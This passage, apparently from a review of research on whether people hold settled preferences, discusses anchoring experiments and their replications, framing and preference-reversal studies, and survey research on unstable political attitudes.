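Suppose two students have identical tastes, but one has a social security number ending in 12 and the other has one ending in 88. The first prices the keyboard at $16 and the second at $56. When a researcher asks again a week later, each student remembers her earlier answer or the reasoning behind it and repeats her price. A researcher who had only these four answers would conclude that the students had very different settled preferences and reported them without noise, even though the whole difference came from the last two digits of their social security numbers.

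A preference constructed when a person is first asked can therefore still produce consistent answers later. Consistent answers show at most that she had the preference before the second question, because the first question may have created it. Ariely and his co-authors make the same point about consistency between choices. A person who remembered all her earlier choices and made every new one agree with them would never contradict herself, whatever her first choice had been.

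Orderly responses to price don't prove that people had valuations before they were asked. Ariely and colleagues cite the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1962 that even shoppers who chose at random from what they could afford would buy less of a good as its price rose, because they could afford less of it.

Coherence also depends on whether a person sees the options together. Shane Frederick and Baruch Fischhoff asked people what they would pay for smaller and larger quantities of household goods such as toilet paper and tuna. When each person priced both quantities, the gap between the two prices was 2.5 times as large as when separate people priced one quantity each. If people had a settled value for six rolls of toilet paper, it should not depend on whether they were also asked about twelve. People who see both quantities know that twelve rolls must be worth more than six, so they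 set the prices further apart.

These results matter more because an anchor's effect can last for weeks. Yoon and Fong measured this in *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments* (2019). In their first main study, 150 students decided whether they would buy each of six products at a price they had drawn from a deck of cards, and then stated the most they would pay. Each extra dollar on the card raised the stated price by 24 cents. When the students were asked again four or eight weeks later, without any mention of the card, each extra dollar still raised the price by about 12 cents. Students who correctly recalled their number were no more affected than students who did not.

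In a second study, with 628 people online, half of the participants said on the first day only whether they would buy at the random price, without stating a price of their own. A week later, the random price affected the prices they stated about as much as it affected those of people who had already stated a price on the first day. The effect therefore did not come only from people repeating an amount they had already named. It also did not come only from people sticking to their first yes or no, because those whose later price contradicted that answer were, if anything, more strongly anchored than those whose price agreed with it.

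In a third study, with 362 people, Yoon and Fong included a group that saw no anchor and compared how far each person's price moved over a week. Prices moved by about $4 less after a low anchor than after no anchor, and by about $2.60 less after a middling one. The arbitrary numbers had made people more consistent, though some of the difference may be a matter of scale, since people with low anchors stated prices about $18 lower to begin with and so had fewer dollars to move. If the anchors had pushed people away from a settled value and they had spent the week returning to it, the anchored prices should have been less stable than the others, and they clearly were not.

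People who had seen a high anchor initially gave valuations about $5 above those of the group without an anchor, but a week later they had come down to the same level. People who had seen a low anchor raised their valuations but remained about $13 below that group. People may have returned to a settled valuation after seeing a high number, or they may find it easier to talk themselves out of spending money than into it.

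### Whether an experience is good or bad

In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) tried to change whether people wanted something at all, not just the price they put on it. Most people would expect to know at least whether they want a thing. The title refers to the episode in which Mark Twain's hero persuades his friends to pay for the privilege of painting a fence.

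Ariely told 146 students in a marketing class at Berkeley that he would give a 15-minute reading of Walt Whitman's poems. Half of them considered whether they would pay $2 to attend, and half considered whether they would attend if he paid them $2. He then announced that the reading would be free and asked who wanted to know the time and place. Of the students who had thought about paying, 35% wanted to know, compared with 8% of those who had thought about being paid.

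At MIT, the researchers asked students to price one, three and six minutes of poetry reading. Students who had first considered paying $10 offered money, on average, while those who had first considered receiving $10 demanded it. Both groups named larger amounts for longer readings. But the researchers had asked the second group for the smallest payment they would accept, so the wording had already presented the reading as a chore.

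The third experiment removed that problem and made it obvious to students that their question was assigned by chance. Ariely first read aloud for about a minute. Both opening questions appeared on the same sheet, and the last digit of each student's social security number determined which one they answered and the dollar amount in it. Everyone then filled in the same scale, which ran from being paid $10 to paying $10. Of the 35 students who answered the question about paying, 49% would attend for free, compared with 9% of the 46 who answered the question about being paid.

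Ariely and colleagues argue that no student could have inferred the quality of the reading from her own digit, and that any pressure to please the experimenter would have been the same in both groups. The second argument is weaker, because each student answered only one of the two questions and may have felt bound by the role it gave her. The averages also limit the claim, because both groups would have needed to be paid to attend, $1.13 for students who had considered paying and $4.46 for the others. The opening question made a large minority willing to go, but the typical student remained reluctant. The size of the sum in that question had no effect, which is odd if this was ordinary anchoring. The question seems to have suggested to students whether the reading was something to pay for or be paid for, but not how much.

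### How well the effect replicates

The original effects were very large, and other researchers soon tried to reproduce them. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), ran four experiments with students in Los Angeles, who produced their anchors by pressing a key on a computer. (The initials stand for willingness to pay and willingness to accept, the highest buying price and the lowest selling price.)

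When 79 students set selling prices for six products similar to those in the original study, the correlations between anchor and price ran from −0.11 to 0.21, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original. When 78 students set buying prices, all six correlations were close to zero. In case their detailed explanation of the pricing rule had made participants unusually careful, the researchers left it out for another 79 students, but the effects stayed small. For simple lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100, they found no significant effect among 108 students. They concluded that anchors do affect prices, but only slightly.

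Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the first sound experiment with 116 students in Bologna, using the original recording. Students asked for an average of 25.20 cents after the 50-cent anchor and 19.60 cents after the 10-cent one. The difference was 0.26 standard deviations, with a plausible range of −0.19 to 0.71, compared with about 0.94 in the original. Only 76 of the students saw an anchor, so the experiment had about a one in five chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it found, though it would almost certainly have detected one as large as the original. The result is evidence against an effect of the original size, but it largely leaves open whether there is a smaller one.

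The students in Bologna also responded less to the length of the sound. They asked for 84% more for 60 seconds than for 10, against 134% more in the original, so relative to duration, the anchor had about as much influence in Bologna as at MIT. Maniadis and colleagues could not investigate this because the original data no longer exist. They also questioned a test statistic in the original paper that seemed to imply more participants than the two anchor groups could have held. But the figure has an innocent explanation, because it equals the 132 participants minus the six experimental groups, as it would if the researchers had estimated the variability of answers from all six groups together.

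Maniadis and colleagues had a more general reason for caution. Suppose that a fraction π of the hypotheses that researchers test are true, that a study detects a true effect with probability 1 − β, and that it reports a false one with probability α. The chance that a significant finding is true is then

(1 − β)π / [(1 − β)π + α(1 − π)]

If one in ten surprising hypotheses is true, and studies use the usual 5% significance threshold and detect 80% of true effects, a statistically significant finding has a 64% chance of being true. If ten teams test the same hypothesis and readers learn only that one of them succeeded, the chance drops to 22%. Two successful replications raise it to 91%.

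A Swedish team led by Oscar Bergman replicated price anchoring with 116 students, finding significant effects for five of six products. Yoon and colleagues then ran three studies to find out why results in Los Angeles had differed. The first, with 116 students, compared social security numbers with numbers drawn from a deck of cards, and classroom participants with volunteers recruited by email. The second, with 82 students, varied whether the instructor introduced the task as a lesson or as an experiment. The third gave 216 people a new anchor for every product and asked about half of them to recall what they had paid for similar things before. Anchors moved prices in all three studies, and none of these variations made a significant difference. Across 30 sets of product prices from five studies, the average correlation between anchor and price was 0.27. Yoon and colleagues found no sign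 that researchers had published only successful studies.

In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2019) report the largest single test of the original procedure discussed here, and they found the opposite result. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 316 people in Amsterdam. Each participant rolled a ten-sided die twice, usually with the experimenter watching, to set a price between €0 and €9.90. Participants then said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price and gave the lowest price they would accept. Each extra euro on the dice raised that lowest price by an estimated 2 cents (plausible range −10 to 14 cents).

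The table shows the ratio between average prices after high and low anchors. A ratio of 1 means the anchor had no effect. For products, wine and lotteries, the ratio compares participants whose anchors were in the highest and lowest fifths, and for sounds it compares the 50-cent and 10-cent groups.

| Study | Participants | What they priced | Price after high anchors divided by price after low anchors |
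| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ariely and colleagues | 55 | Buying six products | 2.2 to 3.5 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | 78 | Buying six products | 0.7 to 1.5 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | 79 and 79 | Selling six products | 1.0 to 1.5, but 3.1 for one calculator |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | 108 | Selling six lotteries | 1.0 to 1.4 |
| Yoon and colleagues | 116 and 82 | Buying six products | 1.3 to 2.2 |
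| Ioannidis and colleagues | 316 | Selling a bottle of wine | 1.07 |
| Ariely and colleagues | 132 | Hearing a sound | 1.50 |
| Maniadis and colleagues | 116 | Hearing a sound | 1.29 |

Chance alone doesn't explain this spread. Yoon and colleagues estimate that raising the anchor by one unit raises buying prices by 0.23 units on average, well above the largest effect consistent with the Amsterdam data. Nobody has identified which difference between the studies explains the gap. The Amsterdam participants set selling prices, but this seems unlikely to explain their weaker anchoring, because Robert Sugden and his colleagues found stronger anchoring for selling than for buying when they compared the two directly.

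Even the favourable average correlation of 0.27 means that the anchor accounts for only about 7% of the variation in what people would pay, compared with 27% for the keyboard in the original experiment. The remaining 93% could come from settled tastes, differences in income, noise, or other momentary influences that experimenters didn't record.

### Information, report or value

Someone who has a settled taste for keyboards can still learn from a price. If she takes a high anchor as a hint about what the keyboard costs or how good it is, she will raise her offer, and the increase won't be arbitrary. Some participants do think this way. Fudenberg and colleagues cite an experiment by Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson in which a third of the participants said that a number based on their social security number was informative, and another in which 57% thought that the experimenter wanted the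 number to influence them. The null result in Amsterdam, where participants rolled the dice themselves, fits this explanation well.

Some participants may read meaning into the number, which could explain part of the effect but can't easily explain all of it. A number from a shuffled deck is plainly random, yet in the studies by Yoon and colleagues it moved prices as much as a social security number did. People also have little to learn from a number about a sound they have just heard. And a late anchor should be as informative as an early one, so this explanation doesn't predict a difference between their effects.

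Another reply is that the anchor changes what people report, not what they value. A person may name a higher price while disliking the sound exactly as much as before. Ariely and his co-authors found some support for this in their data. They asked the 90 students in the higher-stakes experiment to rank the sound among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, and the anchor had no effect on the rank. In the experiment with three sounds, participants chose at the end between hearing a sound and having a finger squeezed in a vice. The anchors made no significant difference to that choice, though 44 people are too few to rule out an effect.

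The decay that Yoon and Fong measured suggests that this reply is about half right. Roughly half of the effect was gone within a week, as it would be if the number had briefly distorted the answers. The other half was still there two months later, when most participants could not recall the number, and it was no weaker with real money at stake than when the questions were hypothetical. If that half is only a distortion of the report, it is one that lasts and that people act on. There is then little difference between the price someone reports and the value she places on the product. The most she would pay for a keyboard is the rate at which she would trade keyboards for money, and she may lack that rate just as the loan rater may lack one between kindness and frankness. The anchored prices are evidence that she had no such rate until someone asked for one, even though the stable rankings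 are evidence that she knew which products she liked better.

Anchors may also move answers only within a narrow band of uncertainty that is fixed by a settled preference. Ariely and his co-authors could accept this, since their own explanation begins with a range. Yoon and colleagues provide some evidence about how wide the band is. In their first study, most participants would pay more than $25 for a keyboard, and most would pay less than $75, so anchors between those amounts covered most of the plausible prices. For chocolates, 91% of participants' prices were already at or below $25, so nearly all anchors above that were too high. The correlation between anchor and price was 0.26 for keyboards and 0.12 for chocolates. Across the pooled studies, anchors had more influence on products for which they spanned more of the plausible prices. That pattern doesn't explain the Amsterdam result,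 because participants there valued the wine at about €6 and the dice gave prices both above and below that.

Random anchors seem to shift valuations more when people have more to work out for themselves. Fudenberg and colleagues found no correlation above 0.08 between anchor and valuation for lotteries such as a 50% chance of $100, where simple arithmetic gives $50 as a natural starting point. Chapman and Johnson found a correlation of 0.45 for a lottery with a 17% chance of $287 and an 83% chance of $18.50. Their lottery was hypothetical and their anchors came from social security numbers, so complexity may not be the only reason for the gap. But few people could say offhand what the second lottery is worth to them, which leaves more room for an arbitrary number to influence their answer.

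## Do wording and response format change the preference or only the answer?

Researchers can often change people's answers by describing the same options in different words, or by asking for a price instead of a choice. Psychologists call each description of the same facts a frame. Neither change should affect the answer of someone with a settled preference, apart from noise.

### Lives saved and lives lost

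Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programs to fight a hypothetical disease expected to kill 600 people in the United States. One group read descriptions of the programs' outcomes in terms of lives saved, and another read them in terms of deaths.

| | Lives saved (152 students) | Deaths (155 students) |
| --- | --- | --- |
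| Certain program | "200 people will be saved": 72% chose it | "400 people will die": 22% chose it |
| Risky program | 1/3 probability that all 600 are saved, 2/3 that nobody is: 28% chose it | 1/3 probability that nobody dies, 2/3 that all 600 do: 78% chose it |

If 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die, so Tversky and Kahneman regard the two versions as effectively identical. They explain the reversal by supposing that each additional life saved adds slightly less value than the one before, and each additional death adds slightly less harm. Suppose, for illustration, that value and harm grow with the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1 and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2, so the certain program looks better. But 400 certain deaths count as −20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths counts as −16.3, so the gamble looks better.

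Both calculations use the same rule, but the first starts from everyone dead and the second from everyone alive. A person who follows this rule has stable attitudes to gains and losses, but she has no ranking of the two programs until a description gives her a starting point.

This effect has replicated much more reliably than price anchoring. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers randomly assigned people to read one version of the disease problem. In the *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences*, 66.2% of participants chose the certain program when they read about lives saved, compared with 36.5% when they read about deaths. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (2023) cites Im and Chen's analysis of the survey, covering more than 100,000 people in 49 countries. They estimated the effect at 0.61 (plausible range 0.57 to 0.66) on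 a standard scale for comparing two percentages. The original result comes to 1.05 on that scale, so the effect is smaller than it first appeared but still substantial.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Response format can reverse an order too. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets with equal or nearly equal expected values. Each pair had a safe bet and a long shot, such as:

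- **Safe bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Its expected value is 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95.
- **Long shot:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Its expected value is 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94.

The students first chose a bet from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Across six pairs, they chose the safe bet 51% of the time but put the higher price on the long shot 88% of the time. On average, they priced safe bets 7 cents below their expected value and long shots $3.56 above it. A student whose prices differed from expected value by these amounts would ask $3.88 for the safe bet in the pair above and $7.50 for the long shot.

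After choosing the safe bet, students put a higher price on the long shot in 83% of cases, whereas they put a higher price on the safe bet in only 6% of cases after choosing the long shot. When they chose the safe bet, they preferred it about as strongly in the cases they later reversed as in those they did not. Their average ratings of preference strength, on a scale from 1 to 4, were 3.10 and 3.06 respectively.

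Lichtenstein and Slovic asked whether unreliable answers alone could produce these figures. In their model, a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability p. He reports the opposite of his true preference with probability r when choosing and with probability s when pricing. Write b for the share of cases in which students choose the safe bet but price the long shot higher, and c for the share with the opposite reversal. The model then implies

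b − c = (2p − 1)(s − r)

If errors are equally common in both tasks, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common. Unequal error rates can produce a gap, but only if true preferences lean towards one bet. The observed shares of the two kinds of reversal were 42.5% and 3.1%. If p is the probability that someone truly prefers a given bet, fitting the full set of answers would require p(1 − p) to be 0.295, but its maximum is 0.25.

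Lichtenstein and Slovic tested the effect in a Las Vegas casino in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, using chips worth 25 cents each. For a typical pair of bets, 87% of the gamblers who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot. Other researchers spent years trying to eliminate the effect. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen objections and possible artefacts. As Slovic recounts, they openly hoped to discredit the psychologists' work as it applied to economics. The reversals persisted when they paid participants according to their answers, let them say they were indifferent, controlled for task order and checked whether people were setting prices as if they were bargaining. Economists ran these sessions in case participants had behaved oddly because the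 experimenters were psychologists.

### Why prices and choices disagree

A preference reversal could come from circular preferences rather than a fault in either way of asking. Someone might prefer the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to $5, and $5 to the safe bet. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, in *The causes of preference reversal* (1990), separated these possibilities by adding a sum of money between the prices a person gave the two bets. Suppose a woman chooses the safe bet but prices it at $3.88 and the long shot at $7.50. The researchers could then ask her to choose between each bet and $5.

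| Long shot or $5? | Safe bet or $5? | Diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long shot | $5 | Her choices run in a circle |
| $5 | $5 | She overpriced the long shot |
| Long shot | Safe bet | She underpriced the safe bet |
| $5 | Safe bet | She did both |

Only 10% of the reversals involved circular (intransitive) preferences. The other 90% were failures of procedure invariance, meaning that different methods of asking produced different preference orders. Overpricing of the long shot alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals.

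Something like anchoring probably causes the overpricing. When people price an attractive bet, they seem to start from the amount they could win and usually adjust it down too little. The safe bet needs almost no adjustment from $4, but the long shot needs a large one from $16. People choosing between two bets have no such starting amount. Tversky and colleagues add that people give a dollar prize more weight when they must also answer in dollars. In a related study, Slovic and colleagues replaced cash with prizes such as a week's pass to local cinemas. Reversals fell from 41% to 24%, so having both the prize and the price in dollars explains only part of the effect.

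The effect also doesn't depend on risk. Tversky and colleagues asked people about two delayed payments, $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years. When choosing between them, 74% took the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher value on the later one when asked to name the smallest immediate sum they would accept in place of each.

Choosing may also distort the weights. Slovic describes a problem about two road-safety programs, one of which saved more lives but at a higher cost per life. When people chose directly, 67% picked the program that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled it in to make the programs equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4% would pick the program that saved more lives. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic explain that people who have to choose look for a reason, and that an easy reason to give is that one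 option is better on the most important attribute. People who fill in a missing figure have to work out a trade-off.

The loan rater could face the same difficulty. If she values frankness more than kindness, she might pick the blunt reply when comparing the two but still score the warm one higher when she sees each alone.

### From inconsistent answers to a missing preference

These experiments support the construction explanation through an argument with three premises:

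1. The two questions are equivalent, because they offer the same options.
2. A person with a settled preference would give the same answer to equivalent questions, apart from random noise.
3. People's answers differ systematically, in a direction that depends on the question.
4. So people were not reporting a settled preference.

The replications and Lichtenstein and Slovic's error model strongly support the claim that the differences are systematic. The claims that the questions are equivalent and that someone with a settled preference would answer them consistently are much easier to dispute. Even if the argument succeeds, people may still have had a ranking that their answers distorted, just as a bathroom scale on carpet misreads a person's weight.

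### What the wording gives away

People who read the two disease questions may not take them to be equivalent. The sentence "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, whereas the description of the gamble covers everyone. A reader could take the sentence to mean that at least 200 people will be saved, and take "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. The certain program then saves 200 or more people in one version and 200 or fewer in the other. Someone who reads the options this way and prefers the certain program to the gamble only in the first version has not contradicted herself.

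The psychologist David Mandel tested this reading in 2014. The framing effect disappeared when he specified that exactly 200 people would be saved or exactly 400 would die, and it returned when he wrote "at least" instead. This seriously weakens the case for treating the disease problem as proof that people have no settled preference.

Two descriptions of the same fact can also convey different information through the speaker's choice of words. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie called this information leakage in 2006. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it was full before, so a listener who hears "half empty" rather than "half full" can reasonably guess that someone has been drinking from it.

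Tversky and Kahneman give the example of American shops that wanted to charge more for paying by credit card. The card industry asked them to call the difference a cash discount rather than a credit-card surcharge. Tversky and Kahneman explain that people object more to a surcharge because they weigh losses more heavily than missed gains. But they also note that each label implies which price is normal. A shopper who resents the surcharge may partly be responding to what the word implies about the usual price.

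Leakage explains much less about preference reversals, because people choose between and price the same bets, with every prize and probability stated. Grether and Plott checked whether asking for a selling price led people to bargain, and still found reversals. Some evidence also suggests that the disease problem doesn't work only on people who are puzzled by unfamiliar wording. In *Online panels in social science research*, about a quarter of the workers on one platform said they had seen the problem before, and prior exposure made no detectable difference to the size of the effect. However, they may have seen only one version, so they may not have noticed that the versions were equivalent.

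### Settled values behind a biased answer

A person could also have settled values but turn them into answers differently for each kind of question. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that people ordered gambles differently when rating how attractive they were than when pricing them. Yet under certain conditions, one set of personal values for money and for chances could account for both sets of answers. Participants behaved as if they added the two values when rating and multiplied them when pricing.

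Combining the same values in a different way can reverse how someone ranks two bets. Suppose she values the chances in a safe bet at 9 and its prize at 3, and the chances in a long shot at 4 and its prize at 7. The safe bet wins by 12 to 11 if she adds these values, but the long shot wins by 28 to 27 if she multiplies them.

This is good evidence that people don't invent everything when a researcher asks. But it doesn't show that she has a settled preference between the two bets unless there is some reason to treat either adding or multiplying as her real way of ranking them. She knows what she thinks of money and good odds, but how she combines them still depends on the question.

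In some cases, however, people clearly have a settled preference that a frame conceals. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 students to make two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of the students, 73% took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, while 3% did the opposite.

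The popular combination gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular one gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined options to 86 other students, all of them chose the better one. Students surely prefer more money to less even before they see the sums added up. The original questions made it hard to see which option that preference favoured, and nearly three-quarters of those who answered them made the same mistake.

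A systematic effect of framing is therefore compatible with a settled preference. If one answer clearly wins once people see that the two questions are equivalent, as with the $10 difference, that suggests the preference was settled. With the disease problem, Tversky and Kahneman write that it isn't obvious which of the two preferences people should abandon, so the construction explanation is more convincing there.

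### When the same people answer both versions

Most framing studies, including the original disease experiment, give each version to different people, so no individual contradicts herself. Random assignment still lets researchers estimate the average effect on individuals. In the pandemic survey, reading about deaths lowered the chance of choosing the certain program by about 30 percentage points. But 30% of people might have reversed their choice completely, or everyone might have become somewhat more willing to gamble, and the percentages alone don't show which happened.

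Tversky and Kahneman gave 205 people both versions of a different problem. In the two-stage version, people had a 25% chance of reaching a second stage and otherwise won nothing. Before the game began, they chose what they would receive if they reached that stage, either $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45. In the one-stage version, they chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. The two versions offer the same odds, because 80% of 25% is 20%. The $30 only seems certain in the two-stage version, but that apparent certainty makes it more attractive.

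Of the 205 people, 104 (51%) gave different answers to the two versions. Of these, 83 chose the $30 in the two-stage version and the chance of $45 in the one-stage version, as Tversky and Kahneman expected, and 21 switched the other way. Noise that affected both versions equally would have split the 104 about evenly. If noise produced the 21 unexpected switches, it probably produced about as many in the expected direction. That leaves 62 people, or 30% of the sample, whose switches need another explanation. Some of them may have had a preference but misunderstood an option because they didn't multiply the probabilities.

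In Lichtenstein and Slovic's last experiment, 14 students made each choice and named each price three times, with real money at stake. Before the final round of each task, the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. When they chose the safe bet, they still priced the long shot higher in 56% of cases. The experimenter then interviewed 11 students who had reversed and explained to them why their answers were inconsistent.

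Six of the 11 changed at least one answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after the experimenter described how he could exploit them. With the prices from the earlier example, a student would buy the long shot for $7.50, swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and sell the safe bet back for $3.88. He would be $3.62 poorer and hold no bet, and the experimenter could repeat the trades. The last two students refused to change anything and insisted that their answers reflected their true feelings.

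The nine who gave way may have realized that one of their answers misreported a settled preference. Or they may have formed a consistent preference on the spot because an increasingly insistent experimenter had shown them that inconsistency was costly. One student said that he used "two different models" for choosing and pricing and that he wouldn't change them.

Slovic reports that in later market experiments, preference reversals eventually disappeared when researchers combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Participants may have learned to report what they preferred, or only to give answers that nobody could exploit.

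### Predicting which way people will move

When the loan rater prefers A on Monday and B on Thursday, neither explanation predicts that she would switch from A to B rather than from B to A. Framing and response format let researchers predict the direction of a switch. If switches came from symmetric noise, those predictions would be right about half the time. Tversky and Kahneman's prediction was right for 80% of the people who switched between the two versions of the lottery. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 93% of the reversals went the expected way.

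Preference reversals are weaker evidence against noise than the disease problem is. Nobody has much reason to ask more than $4 for the safe bet, but someone who prices carelessly can ask anything up to $16 for the long shot. Random pricing errors can therefore raise the long shot's price more than the safe bet's, much as symmetric noise produced lopsided choices in Bhatia and Loomes's examples. Collins and James (2015) argue that response mode and random variation in choice together explain preference reversals. This kind of explanation fits the disease problem less well, because both versions ask for a choice and the outcomes and odds stay the same.

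Averaging doesn't remove framing effects either. In the pandemic survey, which had a very large sample, most people preferred the certain program in one version and the gamble in the other.

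## Can answers be built on the spot from lasting attitudes?

A person whose answer depends on the wording may still draw on something lasting. Survey researchers have argued about what that is since the 1960s, because they often get different answers when they interview the same people about politics several times. In January and June 1980, for example, interviewers asked about 830 Americans whether the United States should try hard to get along with Russia. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, sorted the answers into four groups: cooperate, be tougher, in the middle, and unsure. Half the people gave answers in the same group both times, compared with about 30% expected by chance. Many of the others moved into or out of the middle and unsure groups, but about a quarter of those who took a side in both interviews switched sides.

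### Two readings of the same panel

Philip Converse, who introduced the idea of non-attitudes, drew a drastic conclusion from changes like these. His 1964 paper used a panel survey, which interviewed the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some questions, people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as they predicted their 1958 answers. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1956 answers should have predicted the 1960 answers less well.

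Converse proposed that some members of the public had fixed views and gave the same answer every time, while the rest had no view and politely picked an answer more or less at random. He wrote that large parts of the electorate "simply do not have meaningful beliefs", even on issues that politicians had fought over for years.

This fits the flat pattern. Suppose 36% of people always give the same answer, with equal numbers on each side, and the other 64% toss a coin each time. (The same mixture reproduced the retest rate for chatbot replies.) The coin-tossers' answers are uncorrelated from one interview to the next, so the correlation across the whole group is 0.36, whether the interviews are two or twenty years apart.

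Christopher Achen reread the same kind of data in 1975 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He assumed that people had true attitudes and that survey questions measured them badly. On that assumption,

observed correlation = reliability × stability

Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from true attitudes, and stability is the correlation between a person's true attitudes at two times. Two interviews can't separate the two quantities, but three can if reliability stays the same and the errors are independent. Write r₁₂ for the correlation between the first and second interviews, and so on. Then

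reliability = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) / r₁₃

If all three correlations are 0.36, reliability is 0.36 × 0.36 / 0.36 = 0.36. Stability is then 0.36 / 0.36 = 1, so true attitudes have not changed at all. If the correlation between the first and third interviews were 0.30 instead, reliability would be 0.43, and stability would be 0.83 over each two-year interval and 0.69 over four years.

The same three correlations therefore fit either a public in which most people have no opinion or one in which everyone has a perfectly stable opinion. The correction assumes that true attitudes exist rather than testing for them, and it treats whatever doesn't last as error.

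Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, an early draft of their theory, summarise the dispute as one between "vague minds" and "vague questions", and find both sides incomplete. Converse later allowed that attitudes could be more or less "crystallized", but nobody explained how to measure crystallization except by checking whether answers were stable. Achen's side estimated that error made up half or more of the variation in typical answers, but Zaller and Feldman complain that "measurement error" was little more than another name for unexplained variation.

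Comparing well-informed people with everyone else can help show whether inconsistent answers come from vague attitudes or vague questions. If the questions are at fault, both groups should struggle with them. Early studies found little difference between the groups, which supported Achen's view that the questions are at fault. But Zaller and Feldman report that when they later used tests of political knowledge to identify informed people, those people's answers varied less by chance.

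### What averaging many questions recovers

Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder revived the measurement-error view in 2008. They averaged people's answers to many questions on one broad subject, such as the government's role in the economy, rather than correcting a single question. The averages were much more stable between interviews than the single answers, and became steadily more stable as the researchers added questions.

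Achen's view predicts this result. If each question measures the same attitude with reliability ρ and has its own independent error, the average of k questions has reliability

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Starting from 0.36, five questions give 0.74, ten give 0.85 and twenty give 0.92.

However, a stable average doesn't require stable opinions on the individual questions. Someone may lean towards government action in general and have no view on whether the state should fund a particular kind of housing. Her average over twenty economic questions would reliably show the general leaning, even if each answer was close to a guess. The loan rater could also show a stable leaning towards warm replies over hundreds of pairs without having a settled preference in most of them.

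Sean Freeder, Gabriel Lenz and Shad Turney challenged the measurement-error view in 2019 by looking at who gives stable answers. They found stability mainly among people who knew which policy positions go together (for instance, which ones belong to the left and which to the right) and who agreed with their own party. Badly worded questions can't easily explain this, because everyone answered the same questions. They concluded that much of the instability lay in the opinions themselves. Even the stable answers may not reflect considered opinions, since a person who knows her party's position can repeat it at every interview without having thought about the policy.

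### A store of considerations

Zaller and Feldman reject the assumption that a person either has one attitude on an issue or has none. They started from long interviews in which the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild asked 28 people about equality. One of them, whom she calls Vincent Sartori, understood the question of whether the government should guarantee incomes, but could not decide because his many opinions conflicted. He thought the rich were mostly undeserving, and he was also angry at people who claimed welfare and refused to work.

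Zaller and Feldman turn this observation into three assumptions:

1. Most people have considerations on both sides of most issues.
2. They answer a question by averaging the considerations that are salient at that moment.
3. Which considerations those are is partly a matter of chance, but recent thoughts are more likely to come up.

On this theory, a person has a lasting store of considerations and constructs a new answer from it each time someone asks. She usually does this in a hurry, using whichever considerations come to mind first.

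Suppose, as Zaller and Feldman do, that 80% of one person's considerations on an issue favour the liberal side and 80% of another's favour the conservative side. If each answers from a single consideration, the first gives the liberal answer 80% of the time and the second gives it 20% of the time. Each will give different answers in 32% of pairs of interviews. If half the population is like the first person and half like the second, the correlation between any two interviews is 0.36, however far apart they are. The store model produces the same correlations as Converse's coin-tossers and Achen's badly measured attitudes.

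This account also predicts that people who think of more considerations before answering should be more consistent, unless their store of considerations is almost evenly divided. The table shows how often a person's two answers would differ if each followed the majority of the considerations that came to mind.

| Considerations that come to mind | Store divided 80 to 20 | Store divided 60 to 40 |
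| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 32% | 48% |
| 3 | 19% | 46% |
| 5 | 11% | 43% |

Zaller and Feldman looked for the considerations themselves in a survey of 457 people in May 1987, 360 of whom were interviewed again in June. The questions covered guaranteed jobs and living standards, government services, and aid to black Americans. Half the participants answered each question and then said what had gone through their minds. The other half heard the question and said what its main phrases brought to mind before answering.

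About three-quarters of people who spoke before answering showed some sign of conflict on each issue over the two interviews, compared with 36% to 48% of those who spoke afterwards. In May, one teacher wanted more government spending because schools were in crisis. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools.

The content of people's remarks also predicted who would change their answers. Among people whose remarks across both interviews were evenly balanced between the two sides, 50% to 63% gave the same answer twice, depending on the issue and survey version. Among those whose remarks all pointed the same way, 73% to 96% did. The balanced groups contained only 7 to 16 people each, so their percentages are rough, but the overall pattern was statistically significant in five of six comparisons.

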